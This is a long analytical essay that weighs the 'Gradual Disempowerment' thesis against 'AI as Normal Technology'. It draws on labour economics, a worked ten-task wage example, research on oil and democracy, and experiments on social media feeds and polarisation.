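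The economic chapter of "Gradual Disempowerment" starts by noting that consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and that about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Kulveit and colleagues call the labour share remarkably stable for over a century. People are therefore both the main customers and the main suppliers. For example, farmers, logistics workers and baristas provide a cup of coffee mostly out of self-interest, and the customer can afford it mainly because she too does paid work.

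Earlier machines left this arrangement intact because each took over a narrow task. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know what to calculate. Following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could compete across nearly all cognitive work, including the work people would otherwise move into. Money would then stop flowing mainly to workers. Unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale, households would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what households want. Boycotts and strikes would lose force, and an industry that people refused to work for could use AI instead.

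Algorithms already make some business decisions about trading, logistics and what to recommend to shoppers. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into handing over hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers as well. The law adds to the pressure because employing a person involves minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, while AI has few equivalent costs. If firms and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, AI will also face weaker human competition when it arrives.

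In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, labour's share of GDP falls towards zero while people live well on investments or state payments. The economy grows quickly, but less and less of it serves human wants. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable.

The usual reply is that new technology creates new jobs. Carnegie Endowment researchers (2026) reduce the wider debate about AI and work to two disputes, over how fast AI improves and spreads and over how strongly it creates jobs. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that only capability matters in the end, because if AI can do everything better than a person and the better worker gets the job, AI will also take any new jobs it creates. The logic is sound, but it applies only once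 AI can do everything better. People could work for decades before then, and AI's effect on their wages during that time may be the opposite of its eventual effect.

### A product with ten tasks

Suppose a product sells for 100 and takes ten tasks to make, each done by a different person for 10. Machines then take over the tasks one at a time, at a cost of 1 each. When machines do nine of them, the firm spends 9 on machines and has 91 left. The product is worthless without the tenth task, so if only one person can do it, she can demand up to 91. Once a machine can do her task for 1, the firm will pay her no more than 1, even though she is as skilled as before.

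| Tasks machines do | Revenue left after paying for machines | Most each remaining worker can earn, if they share it equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 95 | 19 |
| 8 | 92 | 46 |
| 9 | 91 | 91 |
| 10 | 90 | 1 |

Both camps can be right at different points on this path. While machines are learning the first nine tasks, automation makes the remaining human work more valuable, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Once machines learn the tenth, Kulveit and colleagues are right that the economy can do without human work. Their chapter includes a simple model in which wages likewise grow at first and then collapse. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, and for the same reason its supporters cannot cite today's wages as confirmation.

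In that model wages collapse before automation is complete, and the example suggests one reason. Nine people have lost their tasks, and if they can learn the tenth task, they will compete for it. Her pay might then fall back to 10. The remaining 81 would go to the owner or, if rival firms cut their prices, to customers. To keep her higher pay, she needs a task that machines cannot do and a skill that few people have.

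Employment depends on how much customers buy. With one worker paid 10 and machines costing 9, the product could sell for as little as 19. At that price, the firm would have to sell ten times as many to keep ten people in work, and customers' total spending would have to rise from 100 to 190. There is enough unmet demand for that with some products but not with many others.

Even after a machine has learned the tenth task, a person can earn more than 1 if her work makes the product more valuable. Suppose customers will pay 120 when she does the task with AI's help and 100 when AI does it alone. The firm can then pay her up to 21, which is the extra 20 plus the 1 it saves on the machine. The extra value could come from better quality or from customers' preference for dealing with people. theahura accepts that this preference will last but thinks it covers a tiny part of the economy, comparable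 to honeymooners buying hand-made wood carvings.

### Jobs specifying and controlling AI

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that an increasing percentage of human jobs and tasks will involve controlling AI. They note that most jobs before the Industrial Revolution were manual, whereas factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots and respond to breakdowns. They also expect specifying what one wants to become a larger part of human work, because it is already a surprisingly large part of any project. As an example of a job with tasks that are hard to automate, they cite Karen Levy's work on truck drivers. Besides driving, truckers inspect and repair the vehicle, secure and guard the freight, and deal with customers and paperwork. Levy expects machines to take over highway driving long before these other tasks.

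Narayanan developed the prediction in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, using software engineering as the main case. He divides that work into deciding what to build, executing the plan by writing and debugging code, and delivering a product that someone can maintain and take responsibility for. Execution was perhaps a third of the work before AI, so even if it took no time, an engineer could finish only one and a half times as much as before. Narayanan thinks deciding and delivering are, if anything, expanding. He compares the change to the move from rowing boats to ships, which replaced rowers with engines but created specialised jobs in steering and navigation.

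Unreliable AI also keeps people in work. Narayanan's team found that the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically over roughly two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, and a firm could safely leave those tasks to it. But if it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, someone has to watch it.

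Small error rates also compound when a product needs many steps. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) covers research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) suggesting that by 2029 AI could succeed 80 to 95% of the time on most of the tasks studied, at a minimally sufficient quality. If the ten tasks in the example had those success rates and failed independently, the whole product would be right between 11% and 60% of the time. A person who could catch the errors would be very valuable, even though AI looked competent at each task.

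But developers can improve reliability, and Narayanan hopes they will. His longer-lasting reason to expect human work to survive is that AI learns best when a computer can verify the answer, which leaves tasks that require judgement to people. theahura counters that developers can pay people to be recorded doing almost any task, and train the next model on the recordings.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, because tools, including AI, extend what people can do. In the keynote, Narayanan described a race between people working with AI and AI working alone, and he thinks the people can win. In the example's terms, he is betting that the product will still be worth 120 with a person involved and only 100 without.

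A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, questions the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to brain power, and it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced that too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would work on controlling AI. But their list of promising control methods includes language models that judge whether an action is safe and simpler AI systems that oversee more capable ones, which would automate some of the supervision. The work left to people may also divide into smaller tasks, several of which a machine can do.

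### Designing AI to work with people

What technology companies choose to build also affects how soon the last tasks are automated. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, and Narayanan (2026) reject the idea that AI inherently favours replacing workers. They call for research on agents that people can work alongside. "White-box" agents would show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they worked, so that a person could step in partway through. Agents would also need to respond faster, because an exchange with a 20-minute wait after every question is not really a conversation.

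Unger and Narayanan illustrate the difference by imagining a world without open-source software, in which coding agents learned to produce finished programs instead of readable code. Engineers could not inspect or modify the programs, so the agents would replace engineers instead of extending their abilities. They think most professions are now close to that position. Public code repositories record each step of software development, but law and medicine have no comparable record of how practitioners reach a result.

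The records needed to build a white-box agent can also train an agent to do the job alone. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge this, and note that companies are already rushing to collect such data, often to automate the work. Better data could therefore help the person doing the tenth task or lead to that task being automated sooner.

They favour a bottom-up, market-driven approach. That should work as long as a person with AI produces enough extra value that firms earn more by involving her. If AI alone becomes almost as good and much cheaper, the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe will push firms to replace her.

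Governments could change that calculation. The Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to be able to fully replace people in less than 5% of work over the next ten years. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026), he nonetheless recommends taxing labour and capital at the same rate and subsidising demonstrations of AI that assists workers. Equal tax rates would remove part of the cost advantage that Kulveit and colleagues think AI has over human employees. A direct tax on automation would go further. In the ten-task example, a tax of 15 on the machine that does the tenth task would let a person earn up to 16 for doing it.

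Korinek, whose work with Stiglitz underlies much of the disempowerment chapter, also wants to steer AI towards raising demand for labour. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to enhance jobs and prepare for future transformation* presents this as a rejection of technological fatalism, much as Unger and Narayanan do. So the two camps can support many of the same policies while disagreeing about whether those policies will protect workers permanently or only for a time.

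### Jobs, pay and the labour share in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that American workers in nonfarm businesses received 52.9% of output as compensation in the second quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Across the whole economy, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers' compensation was 49.6% of gross domestic income from July to September, and that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

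This looks like the decline that Kulveit and colleagues predict, but most of it happened before generative AI existed. The nonfarm labour share was about 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company. GDN Online attributes the long fall to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation.

Inflation explains much of the latest drop in labour's share, which falls when pay grows more slowly than productivity and prices combined. In the second quarter hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7%, output per hour at 1.4%, and the prices of what nonfarm businesses produced at 7.0%, so most of the gap came from prices. Productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, the same as its average since 1947.

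Total working time did not shrink either. Hours rose by 0.2% over the year to the second quarter, while output rose by 2.5% and real hourly pay fell by 0.1%. Hiring Lab (2026) sees a possible structural shift in firms' ability to produce more with about the same labour, and lists early effects of AI as one of several explanations. National totals cannot separate these explanations. Doing so would require comparing pay and employment in jobs that use AI heavily with those in similar jobs that do not.

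In his keynote, Narayanan gives evidence from individual occupations. Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would soon outperform radiologists, but their numbers have since grown. AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. Narayanan and his colleagues also looked at companies that blamed AI for software engineering layoffs, and found that every one was under financial pressure. These examples are good evidence against the idea that people lose their jobs as soon as AI can do the central task. But the figures for radiologists and translators don't measure pay, and a translator who kept her job may have taken a large pay cut.

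The ten-task example may also leave something out. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote that no identified ability at which radiologists outperform AI seems to explain why they still have jobs, and suggested that "maybe jobs aren't mere bundles of tasks". For example, patients may want a person to take responsibility for a diagnosis. Custom and regulation could also be keeping radiologists employed, and either could change.

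The best description of what happens inside firms is *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a study by an MIT working group with funding from Google and the Siegel Family Endowment. Between 2023 and 2025 the researchers interviewed people responsible for AI at more than 20 companies in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing, and held events with representatives of more than 50. Where firms used generative AI, professional and technical staff increasingly supervised a process instead of carrying it out. For example, some customer service representatives moved from talking to customers to overseeing a chatbot that did so.

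This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. However, the companies were mostly large and established, and the interviewees were often managers rather than the people whose jobs had changed. Armstrong and Shah did not measure effects on total employment, which they consider too early to judge. They found no consistent evidence that the tools raised or lowered the skills jobs required.

### Whether supervising AI gives workers bargaining power

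Supervising machines is an old kind of work, and its pay varies widely. Armstrong and Shah note that people who operate complex systems in nuclear power and aerospace tend to have interesting, well-paid jobs, while those who oversee automated equipment in factories often earn less. They see a similar range emerging with generative AI, from tedious review of a model's writing to skilled troubleshooting.

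The ten-task example helps explain the range. Only some people who supervise machines can stop production by leaving. A nuclear plant cannot safely run without qualified operators, and new ones take years to train. But if the employee overseeing a customer service chatbot walks out, the chatbot goes on answering customers, and her employer may not notice its mistakes for weeks.

AI can also weaken a supervisor's position without doing her job. Several companies in the MIT study used AI to help novices perform like more experienced workers. Armstrong and Shah say such tools might let nurse practitioners take on tasks reserved for doctors, and earn more. That would be good for nurse practitioners and probably for patients, but it would also make doctors' skills less scarce.

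Good supervisors may remain scarce. Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT, co-wrote a paper that treats human checking as the limit on how much work firms can safely give to AI. He told the futures magazine Farsight that the ability to audit AI's output builds up over years of experience and is hard to reproduce artificially, so firms that cut too many staff could be overwhelmed by useless machine work. In the example, an experienced checker would be the person who can ask for 91.

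But supervising AI may erode the experience it requires. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an August 2026 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that repeated requests for approval may make people pay less attention, and that long periods of automation may weaken the skills they need to supervise. The economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika argue in The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) that tools meant to automate a task fully can, when they fall short, undermine the human expertise needed to catch their errors. Narayanan warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people give AI the tasks they have not yet mastered and then lose what skill they had. This loss of skill might at first make the remaining experts more expensive, but eventually an employer would have little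 reason to pay a supervisor who approves everything.

The law can give supervisors power that the market does not. Narayanan often compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. A reader of the keynote commented that a crane operator also has regular training, a licence and an employer with insurance. A law requiring a licensed professional to sign off on an AI's diagnosis or contract would keep the tenth task in human hands even after a machine could do it for 1. Employers would then have a strong financial reason to lobby for repeal, and the professionals' bargaining power would depend on whether the government resisted.

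## Oil states as a test of government that does not depend on taxpayers

A law that keeps licensed people in charge of AI lasts only as long as legislators support it, and their support depends partly on what they need from voters. Kulveit and colleagues argue that modern governments represent their citizens largely because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that was funded by taxes on AI profits, and used AI to run its offices and its army, would have much less reason to represent them. No such state exists yet, but several states get most of their revenue from oil, which also earns a great deal of money with few workers. Political scientists have studied for decades whether the governments of these states are less accountable to the public.

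### What a government needs people for

Money is the easiest of these needs to measure. The US federal government collected about $4.9 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, according to Treasury accounts. The individual income tax supplied 49%, payroll taxes 35% and the corporate income tax 11%. Payroll taxes fall almost entirely on earnings from work. The individual income tax also covers dividends, capital gains and business profits, but wages are the largest part of the income it taxes, so work probably supplied well over half of federal revenue. To replace payroll taxes alone, corporate tax revenue would have had to be more than four times as large.

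A government that relies on taxing workers loses money when people lose their jobs or move abroad. If labour's share of income kept falling while AI companies' profits grew, legislators would have to shift taxes onto those profits, and mass unemployment would then cost the treasury much less.

Governments also depend on officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. A law has no effect until tax inspectors, judges and police officers carry it out, and any of them can delay an order, leak it or resign. An AI system might handle benefit claims faster and more fairly than an overworked clerk, which could give a minister good reason to adopt one, but it would be much less likely to object to a cruel new rule. Soldiers' refusals have sometimes decided who governs. The coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament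 building.

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate this work for ordinary reasons, such as saving money and keeping up with rivals. In their account, as a state comes to need the cooperation of fewer people, it has less to lose by ignoring its citizens, even if no ruler plans a tyranny.

### The theory of the rentier state

Hussein Mahdavy's 1970 study of Iran gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning, a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. A rent is income far above the cost of production, as when oil sells abroad for much more than it costs to pump. Hazem Beblawi later added that the money must go directly to the state and that only a few people do the work of earning it. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series, argues that advanced AI will resemble coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because building it takes immense capital, a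 few companies and states will probably control it, and those who collect the profits will not need people for revenue.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used case studies to work out how oil money might protect a government from its citizens. The government can keep taxes low, so that fewer people ask how it spends their money. It can buy support with jobs and favours, and use its wealth to stop independent businesses and associations from forming. It can also pay for a stronger security force.

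Some case studies fit the theory well. Jill Crystal found that the discovery of oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchant class. Laurie Brand found that pressure for political representation grew in Jordan as foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s. But John Waterbury objected that heavy taxation in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

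*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* uses the same theory to argue for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The theory does not imply such poverty either, since a ruler who fears unrest can spend oil money to keep people comfortable. The Gulf monarchies look more like what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say.

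### Whether oil keeps countries undemocratic

Until 2001, most of the evidence came from the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian whether or not the country had oil. Ross used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 to 10 for democracy and measured oil by the value of fuel exports as a share of GDP. He tested whether fuel exports predicted the democracy score five years later, after allowing for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier score.

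A rise of one standard deviation in oil reliance was associated with a fall of about half a point in a country's democracy score over five years. For a country as reliant as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were worth about 45% of GDP, the estimated loss was 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its income mostly goes to private owners.

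The evidence that oil hinders democracy through taxation is weaker. When Ross accounted for the share of government revenue from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17%. The effect of taxes also faded quickly when he looked two or three years ahead instead of one. If oil does hold back democracy, most of the effect seems to come from something other than taxes.

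A larger problem is that oil states differ from other countries in many ways a statistical model can miss. A badly governed country may also depend on oil because it produces little else. One remedy, called fixed effects, is to compare each country only with its own past. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed this weakness in 2011. Using fixed effects and data covering 1800 to 2006, they found no evidence that oil or other resources held democracy back. They also followed 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

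Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Oil had no clear effect before the 1970s, but it strongly inhibited democratisation from about 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships became democracies at almost the same rate whether or not they produced oil. After 1980, those without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of the producers, defined as countries with at least $100 of oil per person a year. With a threshold of $500, the difference was fivefold.

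They also objected to the count of 53 countries because it included no comparison group. Many of those countries had become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil had made much more progress over the same period.

They attribute the change to governments beginning to receive the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international oil companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, almost every oil-exporting country in the developing world took over foreign companies' assets, and most of the rest negotiated better terms. If the cause were oil itself, or the kind of society that has it, the date should not matter. The timing supports the narrower claim that income from outside the tax system protects rulers, though other things also happened around 1980, including a wave of democratisation that many oil states missed.

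Political scientists still dispute the size of the effect. *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* argues that the Arabian Peninsula distorts the results, because some of its small monarchies stayed independent for reasons connected to oil. A dataset of today's countries includes those monarchies but omits the territories that larger states absorbed, and this can make oil look more harmful to democracy than it is. Ross's own figures give the objection some support, since his estimate of oil's effect fell by about 60% when he allowed for conditions specific to the peninsula.

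Ross later made a more limited claim in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), which found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. This finding does not establish how petroleum affects countries that are already democratic, which is the question that matters most for the dispute over AI.

### Norway, Venezuela and the strength of earlier institutions

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as an "amplifier of existing instabilities in our society". If AI only amplifies existing instabilities, democratic backsliding should be worst where democracy is already weak, and strong democracies should remain strong. But if governments represent people mainly because they depend on them, and AI reduces that dependence, strong democracies should weaken too, even if it takes longer.

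Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, tested something close to this with data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They estimated, separately for democracies and autocracies, how a country's reliance on resource income affected its chance of being a democracy the following year. Greater reliance made autocracies less likely to democratise, an effect that built up over time, but it made no appreciable difference to whether democracies survived.

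Wiens and his co-authors explain this by the order of events. In Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States, citizens could already hold their leaders to account before oil revenue became important, so voters and legislators could watch how the government spent it. An autocrat who receives the same money faces no such scrutiny and can spend it on staying in power.

Other evidence fits the word "amplifier" even better. Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, studied what happened when the price of a country's main export changed, which few countries can control. Windfalls had no effect on democracies and almost none on entrenched autocracies, but they made less secure autocracies more autocratic. For example, the price of oil, Kazakhstan's main export, doubled in the three years before 2002. That year the president introduced strict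 rules for political parties, and the number of legal parties fell from nineteen to eight.

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that oil did not harm. It had a constitution from 1814 and a well-established parliament when companies found large amounts of oil in its waters in 1969. In Venezuela, the oil industry grew up under dictators, and lasting democracy began only in 1958. By 1995 the two countries relied on oil to a fairly similar degree, with fuel exports worth about 13% of GDP in Norway and 19% in Venezuela. Norway is still one of the world's most democratic countries, while Venezuela has become an autocracy.

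The contrast supports the view that earlier institutions matter, but it also shows how little evidence there is. Ross lists sixteen countries whose fuel exports exceeded 13% of GDP, using figures mostly from 1995. Only Norway and Venezuela were long-standing democracies, and Venezuela's democracy collapsed. It had many other problems, so this does not prove that oil was responsible. Still, a finding that oil does not harm democracies comes mostly from democracies that never relied on it much.

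Not every statistical study agrees with that finding either. Many autocracies publish poor data, and researchers often drop countries with missing figures. Ranjit Lall kept those countries in his analysis by using multiple imputation, which estimates the missing values many times. His results indicate that oil and other non-tax revenues prolong dictatorships and also destabilise democracies. *Oil discoveries and democracy* describes the wider research on existing democracies as ambiguous, with some studies finding that oil stabilises them and others finding no such benefit.

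On balance, the oil evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Several established democracies have received large oil revenues without having to tax voters for them, and most have remained democratic. Norway, for example, is evidence against the view that only dependence on taxpayers holds a democracy together.

### How AI revenue would differ from oil revenue

Kulveit and colleagues can explain Norway's experience. After Norway found oil, its people kept working and paying taxes, and the government still needed them as teachers, nurses, police officers and soldiers. Oil gave the state a second source of income. AI could take away much of the first by replacing workers whose wages governments now tax, and it could also do the work of officials and soldiers. Norway is therefore good evidence about what happens when a state gains another source of income, but weak evidence about what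 happens when it needs its people's taxes and work much less.

This difference could also make established institutions less protective. Wiens and colleagues think democracies resist the effects of oil because citizens have the means to monitor leaders and stop them from dismantling the rules. Voting does not depend on having a job, but some of the other means do. A general strike can stop a government from ignoring an election result, and an official can reveal what ministers are hiding. If AI did most of the work, citizens might keep their formal rights but find them harder to enforce.

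The theory also has a gap that makes the loss of wage taxes look less serious. In the account that Wiens and colleagues draw on, rulers gave up power to people who could withhold money, for instance by moving a business abroad or hiding its income. This describes merchants better than employees, whose tax is deducted before they are paid. Most workers today have little individual power to bargain with the treasury, yet governments represent them. Their power comes either from another source, such as the vote, or from their importance to the economy as a whole.

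The same reasoning suggests that a government relying on the profits of a few AI companies would be accountable to those companies. Unlike an oil field, which cannot move, an AI company can threaten to build its next data centre abroad or report its profits there. This could be worse for citizens than living in a rich oil state, whose rulers at least control the money themselves. It would resemble the years before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil. Andersen and Ross found no clear harm to democratisation in that period, but oil also brought governments much less money then than it did later.

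AI may not produce profits as large as oil's. Oil keeps its value in the ground, but a model can lose much of its value within months if a competitor releases a better or cheaper one. If competition kept prices low, most of the benefit would go to the businesses and people who use AI. A government could then tax sales or many ordinary companies, and would depend less on a few large ones.

A tax on AI use could pay for schools and pensions when revenue from wage taxes falls. But the more it raises, the closer the country comes to living on income that most of its people do nothing to produce. Sending every citizen a share would give people money but would not restore the leverage they had as workers, because they could not cut off the revenue by refusing to work. Their claim to the money would depend on law and on the government's willingness to obey it.

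### Armies without soldiers

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI because it "involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics" that need deeper analysis than their essay can give. When they compare AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, they repeat the exclusion and agree that military AI is a concern.

That limit is reasonable for an essay about civilian technology, but it leaves out one of the three ways governments depend on people. The essay addresses the other two. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep their jobs, which would preserve taxes on wages, and they expect organisations to keep people in control of AI, which would apply to government offices as well as companies. They rely mainly on the market to maintain this control, and on regulators where the market fails.

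Neither protection works in the same way for an army, because an army has no customers who can go elsewhere, and the government that would regulate it also commands it. "AI as Normal Technology" gives reasons not to expect countries to race each other into careless use of civilian AI, but those reasons do not apply to armies, because a general who believes that a rival is about to automate its forces has a strong reason to hurry.

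Oil states cannot fill this gap, because they still need soldiers despite their oil money. Ross found that countries with more oil exports spent a larger share of national income on their armed forces, but he found no significant link between oil and the share of the workforce in uniform. People still had to operate the equipment these governments bought, and those people could refuse an order or turn on the government. Caselli and Tesei count nine successful coups since independence in Nigeria, one of the most oil-reliant countries in Ross's data.

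Armies have overthrown many elected governments, including Nigeria's, and weapons that reliably obeyed the lawful authorities would make such coups harder. But those weapons would also obey an elected president who refused to leave office, unless someone else had the power to stop them. Even without a coup, a government that no longer needed soldiers' consent could ignore protests that would have forced an earlier government to compromise.

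Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that institutions should handle this too. Legislatures control military budgets in most democracies, and they could require that people command and operate any force used at home. Such a law would be easiest to pass while armies still needed many soldiers. The essay does not make this argument, so it gives no reason to think that legislatures would act in time, or that a government with an automated army would keep obeying them.

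## Social media as a case of late institutional response

Legislatures do not always act in time. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the example of the recommendation algorithms that choose what appears in a social media feed, which they count as a kind of AI. TikTok's success put pressure on its competitors to rely more heavily on these algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies arguably paid too little attention to safety and that market forces did not make the socially beneficial product the profitable one. They add that regulators were slow to act.

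### Why regulators were slow

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the failure by comparing social media with transport. When a car crashes, investigators can often trace the harm to a fault in the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Tracing harm to a social media feed is far harder. If a man grows angrier about politics over five years, the cause may be his feed, his friends, his television or the news itself. They describe the research on these effects as inconclusive and contested.

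Transport also had more than a century to develop safety standards. In the early decades of motoring, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. The US Congress passed its first major vehicle safety law in 1966, 58 years after Ford began selling the Model T. Courts, engineers and the public have had much less time to work out what a safe social media feed would be.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They therefore want governments to gather evidence and require transparency early, and ethicists to identify problems before a product spreads. They also accept that slow regulation is a problem even if AI spreads no faster than earlier technologies. Their argument that AI will spread slowly is little reassurance here, because regulators had many years to respond after Facebook introduced its news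 feed in 2006.

For structural risk theorists, this is a large concession. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were concerned with harms that would remain about as likely even if one careless or malicious person behaved better, and much of the damage in Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios fits this description. There is no single accident to investigate when people stop trusting what they read, and no single company loses its reputation when a government comes to need its citizens less. If institutions respond well mainly to harms they can trace to a product, they will respond worst to the harms structural risk theorists fear.

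The example would be less worrying if social media feeds had done little political harm, because regulators would then have been slow to fix a smaller problem than critics thought.

### What experiments on feeds have found

The largest set of experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In one, the researchers replaced some users' algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results. These users spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw about half as much uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. After three months the researchers found no significant change in users' views on political issues or in affective polarisation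 (hostility towards the other party).

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a similar result. The researchers cut what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes.

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and offered 27% of them $150 each to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The others received $25 for staying off for one week. The effects on polarisation, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were all close to zero, but staying off reduced political participation, mostly online.

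These results don't show that the platforms are harmless. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the study period, so the comparison group did not see the usual feed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that users with a chronological feed also saw posts their friends had found through the algorithm and shared.

An experiment on a few thousand people also doesn't change everyone else's incentives. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that ranking algorithms could influence attitudes indirectly, by changing what people choose to post. If politicians write angrier posts because anger spreads, someone who quits Facebook still lives among people who read those posts and still votes in elections where those politicians run. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that their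 experiment could not measure such society-wide effects.

Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find political effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds for a week in the summer of 2024, without needing the company's cooperation. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension pushed those posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Among the 1,256 people who completed the study, those who saw fewer such posts rated supporters of the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 than a comparison group did. Those who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each shift equals at least three years of the long-run rise in hostility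 between the parties.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested a similar approach for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 they gave 9,386 people either the ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives, such as a feed with more political posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it usually widens in two and a half years. Their broader index of polarisation fell by only 0.03 of a standard deviation. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, so a company could make its feed less divisive without losing much of its audience. The browser extension worked only on desktop computers, and Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform made the change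 itself.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most relevant to late regulation, which compares turning an algorithm on with turning it off. In the summer of 2023, the experiment randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among these users, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on policy and current events than those who did not, by 0.12 of a standard deviation. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Their party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not change.

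Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm affects whom people follow. It led people who started using it to follow conservative activists, and posts from followed accounts appear in the chronological feed too. This could also explain the null result from 2020, since the Facebook users in that study had already spent years with an algorithm.

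A move towards conservative opinions is not a harm in itself, but the finding suggests that a feed's influence can outlast the feature that caused it. If so, banning algorithmic feeds today would not undo the effects they have already had. The evidence comes from only one platform under one owner, and people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The experiments by Piccardi and Stray give some reason for optimism, because both changed the attitudes of existing users. At this late stage, a rule about which posts feeds promote might therefore achieve more than a ban on algorithmic feeds.

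None of these experiments can show whether feeds made a whole country more divided over 15 years. Researchers would need to compare similar societies with and without feeds. Almost every rich society adopted social media at about the same time, so a regulator who insists on that evidence before acting may never get it.

### AI and elections

Many people expected AI to damage democracy first through fake messages from campaigns or foreign governments. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, recounts how automated calls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024. The calls came days before the state's presidential primary and urged people to "save their vote" for November.

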